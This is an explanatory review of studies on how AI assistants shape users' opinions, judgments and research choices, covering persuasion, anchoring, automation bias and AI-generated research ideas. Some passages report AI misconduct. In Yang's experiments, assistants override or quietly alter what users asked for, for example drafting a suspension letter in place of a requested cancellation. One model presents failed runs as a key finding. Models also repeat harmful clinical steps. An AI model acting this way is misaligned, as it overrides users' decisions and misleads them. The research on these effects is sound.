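*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written history slightly shifted readers' opinions even when nobody had asked for a political slant. 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests over the curriculum in 1968, either in summaries from Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o, which was told to write as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate, but GPT-4o's readers gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The difference was 0.1 points on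 a five-point scale (d = 0.14). It rose to 0.21 when the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing.

These two results may be compatible. Most American voters have heard arguments about gun control for years, while few know much about the Seattle strike, so a summary of the strike has more room to influence them. Shu and colleagues also used Wikipedia as the baseline, and Wikipedia frames events through its own choice of facts. Their experiment therefore shows that readers' opinions depend slightly on which source they consult, without establishing which source is closer to neutral. Like these readers, the geography student who came to believe that tree cover explains heat was new to her subject, and the assistant's answer was among the first things she read about it.

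### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Experiments on deliberate persuasion suggest how large the effects can become. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved their ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group, while a version from August 2024 moved them by less than 9. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in their later training, so a developer's choices in that training can have a large effect on how persuasive a model is.

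The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This resembles the advantage of autocomplete over a list, but it is only weak evidence that people persuade themselves, since a nine-minute conversation can contain many more claims than a short message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used interaction to make people think an issue through for themselves. This was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

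Shifts in preferences between candidates have been smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. However, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots and advertisements directly and found that, across three policy issues, a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot typically wrote only 281 words, which may have left it little room for the facts that were so persuasive in Britain.

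Nature Asia points out that the participants in Lin's experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them. People using autocomplete or asking a factual question usually aren't told to expect persuasion. They may be less wary, but they also encounter far less argument, so the figures from deliberate persuasion are a better guide to what a developer or client could achieve by trying than to everyday influence.

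### How long the shifts last

Most of the shift from a single conversation fades, though some of it can last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained after a month. In Lin's experiment, about a third remained weeks later, according to PsyPost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up, with 2,782 people contacted again after five to ten months. By then, 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If all these shifts faded at the same rate, a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points after a month and to between 1 and 2 points after five to ten months.

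There is no comparable evidence for autocomplete. The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues covered only the short term, and Aldahoul and colleagues also measured opinions straight after the chat. One session with an assistant may well have no lasting effect, but people return to the same assistant day after day. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that a small shift could build up or be renewed each time, which a single-session study cannot test.

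A temporary shift in opinion is enough to change some decisions. The student chose her project within days of reading about trees, and she will still be working on it long after that first impression has faded.

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what a person does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. Signing a petition takes much less commitment than choosing a research project, but the result is a reason not to treat changes in opinion as a measure of what people choose to pursue.

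### Held and expressed opinions

The opinion people express in a survey may differ from the one they hold. Someone who has just written five sentences praising social media may answer favourably mainly to be consistent. This is less likely because the surveys included unrelated questions, and because people kept their new position even after the researchers revealed the bias, which gave them an easy excuse to abandon it. A shift that lasted for weeks, after people had stopped thinking about the essay, would be stronger evidence that their opinions had changed.

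An assistant can also change the opinion that other people see without changing the writer's own. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

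Participants edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, mostly in minor ways. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. About half the time, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made the writers seem clearer and much better informed. The differences were largest when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, but they remained when it was told to improve or rewrite the writer's full paragraph.

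Most writers disliked the idea of appearing more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 people, telling them that AI tends to have this effect changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. They may have accepted a bolder version of their opinion because the paragraph was clearer. Röttger and colleagues then trained a system to select versions closer to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%.

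If people infer their opinions partly from what they have written, approving a bolder paragraph could eventually make their own view bolder. Röttger and colleagues studied readers' impressions, so their results can't show whether this happens. But in an experiment with 7,996 new readers, they found that AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and they detected no difference where it had changed this little.

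## First answers and first framings: anchoring, defaults and automation bias

People often see an assistant's answer before they have worked out their own. That answer can then affect what they look for and what they decide, whether or not it changes their opinions. Psychologists study this as anchoring, the default effect and automation bias, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

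Suppose a physician is about to examine a patient with a cough and shortness of breath. She first reads an AI summary that gives pneumonia as the leading diagnosis, at 70% probability. The patient also has a swollen calf, a sign that a blood clot may have travelled to the lungs.

- Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgment. After examining the patient, the physician puts the chance of pneumonia at 55%. Without the AI's figure she would have said 30%.
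- The default effect is the tendency to keep the option that takes no action to keep. The software has already ticked a chest X-ray and antibiotics on the order form, and she leaves the ticks where they are.
- Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to look further because it raised nothing, when other evidence should have prevailed. She treats the patient for pneumonia despite the calf.

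Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as the physician would if she prescribed antibiotics for what is really a clot. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as she would if she never checked for a dangerous drug interaction because the summary mentioned none.

The three effects differ in what would make them go away. The default effect would disappear if the form made the physician tick the boxes herself, even with the same advice beside them. Automation bias would disappear if she stopped trusting the machine. Anchoring is harder to remove, because a number can influence people even when they know it means nothing.

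### Measuring the pull of a first number

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. Participants watched it stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Absurd numbers can also act as anchors. In 1984, George Quattrone and colleagues influenced people's estimates by first asking whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees.

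In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to measure the effect, now known as the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate in the high-anchor group − median estimate in the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose their anchors by having a separate group make estimates without any and taking the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates.

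Unlike a spin of a wheel, an AI's estimate usually contains some information, so ignoring it completely would often be a mistake. Studies of advice therefore tend to use another measure, the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. That weight is reasonable when the advice is honest, independent of one's own estimate and about as accurate, but on average people move only about 30% of the way.

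In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI's estimates influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew when time was short. Much of this influence was probably useful, because performance improved overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

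A shifted estimate does not always change a decision. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant numbers strongly affected doctors' judgments of risk but not their choice of treatment. A misleading figure in an assistant's answer may likewise change how important a problem seems to someone but not whether they work on it.

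### Automation bias with language models

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of pilots, medical staff and military personnel. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on the system, from bias, a tendency to adopt its advice without checking it independently, and explained both by how people divide their attention. On this account, people with several things to do will spend less time checking a system that is usually right, even if they are not lazy or gullible.

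*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Average scores were 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

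That difference is an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones may have been about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap could reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice did push accuracy below its unaided level.

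Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong, compared with a fall from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a real product that made so many errors.

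Studies that plant errors show what happens when an AI is wrong, but a good system is wrong much less often than the AI in those studies. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis from lung tissue, pathologists lost accuracy by adopting an AI error in only 12 of 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors made the pathologists less accurate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in real clinics, where doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the case. This is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, although a comparison of notes could easily miss a few decisions it influenced.

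Errors of omission are harder to measure, because nothing records when someone stops looking. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied something close to this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used would almost always be wrong.

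In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. In another, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In a third, people with AI got 10% of the answers right with an average confidence of 76, while people without it got 28% right with an average confidence of 30. The low accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, since several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The drop in people declining to answer matters more for what people choose to pursue, because someone given a plausible answer may feel that the matter is closed when they would otherwise have had a question to look into.

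### Why a framing can have a stronger hold than a number

New evidence can correct a wrong estimate, but a framing also affects which evidence a person collects. If the physician starts from a 70% chance of pneumonia, a clear X-ray will lower it. If she starts by asking which infection the patient has, she may order only tests for infections and never order the scan that would have shown the clot. Similarly, better satellite data could correct the geography student's belief about how much trees matter, but she would learn nothing from it about tenants' bedrooms.

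Design researchers call a related problem design fixation, in which a designer sticks too closely to an example or an early idea. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers and engineering students design problems, and showed some participants an example solution. Their designs shared more of the example's features, including its flaws, than the designs of participants who hadn't seen one. The example for a spill-proof coffee cup had a straw, and people copied it even though the instructions ruled out straws.

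Generative AI can make fixation worse. In a 60-person experiment that Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues published in 2024, people who had an AI image generator stayed closer to an initial example than those who worked without support. They also produced fewer ideas, and the ideas were less varied and less original. An image generator can produce any number of alternatives, but they depend on what the person asks for, and a person already thinking about the example will probably ask for something similar.

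These studies do not directly compare misleading numbers with misleading framings, so the claim that framings influence people more strongly rests mainly on reasoning about how each works. That influence can also be helpful when a first framing introduces an alternative that a person would have missed.

### When the assistant accepts the user's framing

The first framing often comes from the user, and the assistant builds on it, returning the same framing with more detail and better prose. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

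Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's suggestions change AI diagnoses, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. Each version first diagnosed a case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, the share of answers that included it rose by 20.4 percentage points on average, partly because the models copied it. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, that share fell by 5.4 points on average, with large differences between models.

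| Model | Change in how often the answer included the correct diagnosis, after a list that omitted it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without and with reasoning | −11.7 and −3.9 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

The newest models in the table, from late 2025, resisted a misleading list much better than GPT-4o did. The misleading lists also recommended next steps that could harm the patient, and the newest models were less reliable at resisting those. GPT-4o repeated 90% of the steps that expert raters thought could cause severe harm, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, still repeated 31%.

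Patients can mislead a model too. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the accuracy of six models fell markedly when simulated patients brought a biased view of their own problem. The models were about as accurate in conversations without the bias as they were on single questions, so the drop came from the framing rather than the length of the exchange.

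A framing can hide the correct answer in diagnosis, but the choice of a research problem usually has no single correct answer, and an accommodating assistant has an advantage there. If the student had mentioned tenants in her first message, the assistant would probably have developed that idea. But if her first two sentences were only the first thing that came to mind, the assistant's habit of developing what she wrote would have committed her to it early.

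### Changing direction later in a conversation

People also change their minds partway through a project. In *When History Overrides Intent* (October 2026), Yang asks whether an assistant lets them. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which an assistant's picture of the user, built up over earlier exchanges, overrides the user's current request without their permission. This is almost the reverse of sycophancy, because the assistant gives too much weight to what the user wanted before.

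Yang first had six models each spend ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether it had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a document that went against the earlier discussion, such as an email offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 supplied it in all 45 conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34 and Kimi K2.6 in 26. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied it in 4, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied every time.

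More than a third of the documents that the models wrote contained changes the executive had not requested, most often an apology or a softer tone. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of the 90 replies, only 9 provided that email, 45 withheld it, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead of the decision.

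Yang then studied what people do with such a document in a scripted exercise. The 360 American participants played an investor who had put $10,000 into a start-up and, with an assistant's help, had written a letter recommending it. After another investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw and told the assistant to draft a cancellation. For 60 randomly chosen participants, the assistant instead drafted a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not point out the difference. Forty-five of the 60 (75%) sent that letter, and 7 sent a real cancellation. When the assistant drafted the cancellation as instructed, 53 of 60 sent a cancellation.

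Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, but it is hard to know how much of that change the letter caused. Even with the obedient assistant, 43% ended up preferring suspension, perhaps because the money was imaginary. Participants rated the assistant that switched the letter as no more likely to question their decision than the obedient one. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, want people to keep real authority to reject what an AI proposes. The investors had that authority, but it was of little use to those who hadn't noticed the change.

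The substituted letter worked somewhat like a default, since approving it took less effort than asking for a correction. But it was not strictly a default, because nothing went out until the participant approved it. A cleaner test would keep the letters the same and vary only which one goes out if the participant does nothing.

People sometimes want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn the architecture. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. In the experiments, by contrast, the assistant acted on its own interpretation of the conversation rather than on a rule the user had set.

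### Remedies and what they cost

Telling people to be careful has a poor record. General warnings about bias failed in the autocomplete experiments, and 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. Making doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce anchoring in Brewer and colleagues' experiment. Other remedies change the order of the work, force people to stop and think, or give them more information.

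An obvious idea is to have people answer before they consult the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers, pasted them into the chat with the case, and could revise them after reading the AI's reply. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when they read the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first.

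The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Physicians who answered first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference was not clearly significant. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians had much to gain from following it. The trial shows that answering first can reduce accuracy when the AI is good. It did not test how much answering first protects people when the AI is wrong, and researchers would have to plant errors in the AI's answers under both orders to find out.

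Having the physician answer first also had a less obvious drawback. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, despite instructions to disregard them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The 3% figure, from the group in which the AI answered first, also suggests that physicians did not simply copy the AI's list.

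One solution is to write down an answer before asking the AI and not share it until the AI has given its own. The geography student could have taken a minute to list her questions about heat, including the one about tenants, before she opened the assistant. The evidence comes from medical cases with right answers, so it is a guess that this habit would help people choose a topic. It would at least have left her a record of the idea she forgot.

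People who record their own answer before seeing an AI's can still give it up when it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer 17 times.

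Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the advice or requiring them to answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that judges its assistant by user ratings would have little reason to adopt them.

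A pause can also discourage people from carrying out a decision they have already made. In another version of Yang's experiment, the assistant asked whether the investor wanted to hear its view before it drafted the cancellation letter. Only 61% sent it, about the same as when the assistant openly resisted (60%) and far below the 88% when it just complied. Some may have been glad of the chance to reconsider. Yang recommends such checks only when the stakes are high enough.

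Giving people a financial reason to reflect had modest effects. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded people of this before every question, those with access to AI asked for its advice less often and got 16% right instead of 11%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41% of the time.

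Explanations do not always help people notice when an AI is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, sources both helped and hurt. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already inclined to agree with the AI may have judged the sources more generously. Still, a source that seems to support a wrong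 answer is probably worse than no source.

Users can also tell the model when they are unsure. When Lopez and colleagues told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones. This takes only one sentence, but users have to know that they are unsure, and seeing a plausible answer makes people feel more certain.

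## AI-generated research ideas: how good each is and how varied they are together

The geography student can't look up whether mapping shade is a better project than studying tenants' bedrooms, whereas a diagnosis eventually turns out right or wrong. Researchers who study AI-generated ideas can either ask experts to rate the ideas or have someone carry them out and rate the results. Ratings from the two methods have differed noticeably.

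Rating ideas one at a time also can't show whether a thousand students would all get much the same idea. Researchers therefore need to measure idea diversity, or how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, separately from the quality of each idea.

### Expert ratings of single ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. They limited the ideas to new ways of prompting language models because such projects need little equipment. Forty-nine researchers, most of them doctoral students, each had ten days to write up one idea on one of seven topics, such as making a model's answers more factual. Each received $300, and the five best-rated ideas earned a further $1,000.

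The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues took the top-ranked ideas on the topics the human writers had chosen. The human and AI ideas all followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style so that the prose would not reveal the source. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

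Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They also rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

The model is now old, and the result also depends on which ideas the human writers chose to submit. These may not have been their best, since someone with a really good idea might prefer to keep it for their next paper.

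### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average and wrote a paper of at least four pages. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' sources, then read the papers and the code.

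| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. On effectiveness, for example, they lost 1.88 points and the human ideas lost 0.05.

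The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but the evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the human ideas were better all along. The AI ideas finished lower on every measure, yet none of those final differences was significant when each project counted as one observation. Most of them become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but the four or five reviews of each project largely reflect that project's quality, so they aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

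This is partly because reviewers of a proposal have to guess how it will turn out, and many assumed the method would work. When they read the finished papers, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on a simple prompt.

The AI ideas also included more plans that were too expensive to carry out. One proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgment. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

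All the projects concerned prompting, so the result may not hold in other fields. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The experiment also banned changes to the method, whereas researchers ordinarily revise their ideas as results come in. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced how eight ideas developed and found that the decisive change in each followed from a specific result or paper. In one project, researchers wanted to teach a model to describe tables in words from only a few hundred examples. Early results showed that the model easily learned to copy words from the table but not to write fluent sentences, so the researchers combined the copying mechanism with a language model that could already write. The ban in Si and colleagues' experiment applied to human ideas too, but the AI ideas had more to gain from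 revision if they started with more flaws.

### Choosing from a list

Someone choosing from an assistant's list of eight projects can learn little from a proposal's appeal about how the project will go. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores given before and after the ideas were carried out. Among the AI ideas, the more exciting a proposal seemed, the less exciting the finished paper tended to be. Li and Chen report a similar problem with judging ideas by their text. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who saw only the text preferred a rewrite that nobody had tested to the version the researchers had carried out.

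A small trial is probably a better guide than the description, but anyone who chooses projects by quick trials will favour those that are quick to try. The geography student's assistant could try out the satellite project in an afternoon, whereas testing the tenants' project would mean finding tenants and getting access to their bedrooms.

Models are also unreliable at choosing the best ideas from the list. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether models prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers. They estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% of the pairs right, which also reflects how much experts disagree about which idea is better. The models scored from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about ten points either way, so even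 the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Models are unreliable judges of novelty in particular. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from October 2026, reports that small changes to an evaluation's set-up can produce very different verdicts. So when an assistant says that nobody has tried a project, the researcher should search the literature to check.

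### Newer models and research work

More recent systems still seem to trade novelty against feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of generating ideas on 40 scientific topics. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the idea generator from the 2024 study scored 7.2 out of 10 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility. The idea stage of The AI Scientist, a program that tries to automate whole research projects, scored 4.7 and 7.9. A new system by Yu and colleagues fell between them, with 6.8 and 5.0. A panel of AI models gave these scores, and its originality ratings correlated only modestly with those of experts (about 0.37), so small differences are weak evidence.

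Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tests models on its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of the criteria. The models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

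*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a new round from November, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard. In the October round, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involve judgment. Choosing a research project is very open-ended. Both rounds come from one organisation with its own idea of good work, so other employers might be easier or harder to satisfy.

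In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a more demanding test of invention by asking models to discover a training technique that would match a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures this year, but mathematicians had already identified those problems, and finding a problem worth solving may be a partly separate skill.

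### How varied one model's ideas are

Si and colleagues found an early sign of low variety in 2024, when they had a model generate 4,000 ideas per topic. They gave the model the titles of all its earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeating them, but only about 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200 per topic, remained after they removed near-duplicates. Anyone who had to produce 4,000 ideas on one topic would repeat themselves, so a fairer test compares the same number of ideas from people and models.

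Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, made such a comparison with 11,683 published papers. About half came from three machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. The study had four steps:

1. A language model extracted the main idea of each paper and rewrote it as a motivation (why the work is worth doing) and a method (how to do it).
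2. It also identified the earlier papers, usually about six, that seemed to have led most directly to the idea.
3. Nine other models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea.
4. GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven types of motivation and seven types of method.

The table lists the types of motivation, with invented examples from the geography student's subject.

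| Type of motivation | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two surveys disagree about which districts are hottest |
| Missing explanation | Nobody knows why some shaded streets stay hot |
| Assumptions that are too narrow | Forecasts assume that every home has air conditioning |
| Missing evidence | Nobody has measured night temperatures in rented bedrooms |
| Bridge | Research on trees and research on rents have developed separately |
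| Failure or risk | Heat warnings miss people who have no phone |
| Scarce resources | Sensors cost too much to cover a whole city |

The seven types of method are combining existing work, extending it to new conditions, making it more reliable, deriving something formally, measuring or mapping, building a tool, and searching for a better solution.

Bridges accounted for 12.1% of the human motivations and 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ones, depending on the model. Methods that combined existing work made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas.

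### Two measures of the difference

Chen and colleagues summarise the comparison with two main numbers. Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets are in their mix of types:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all types, of the difference between the two sets' shares (ignoring minus signs)

Suppose there are only three types of motivation. Of the human ideas, 20% are bridges, 40% seek an explanation and 40% seek evidence. For the AI ideas, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, and the distance is half of that, 0.4. So 40% of the AI ideas would have to change type for the two mixes to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no type in common.

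Normalized entropy measures how evenly a single set is spread over the types. If p is the share of each type:

normalized entropy = −(the sum, over all types, of p × log₂ p) ÷ log₂(number of types)

The entropy is 1 when every type is equally common and 0 when all the ideas are of one type. In the example, the human sum is 0.46 + 0.53 + 0.53, or 1.52. The base-2 logarithm of 3 is 1.58, so the human entropy is 1.52 ÷ 1.58, or 0.96. The AI sum is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.30, so the AI entropy is 0.82.

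Two sets of ideas can be equally varied but have different mixes. If the AI shares were 40%, 20% and 40%, the entropy would also be 0.96, but the distance from the human ideas would be 0.2.

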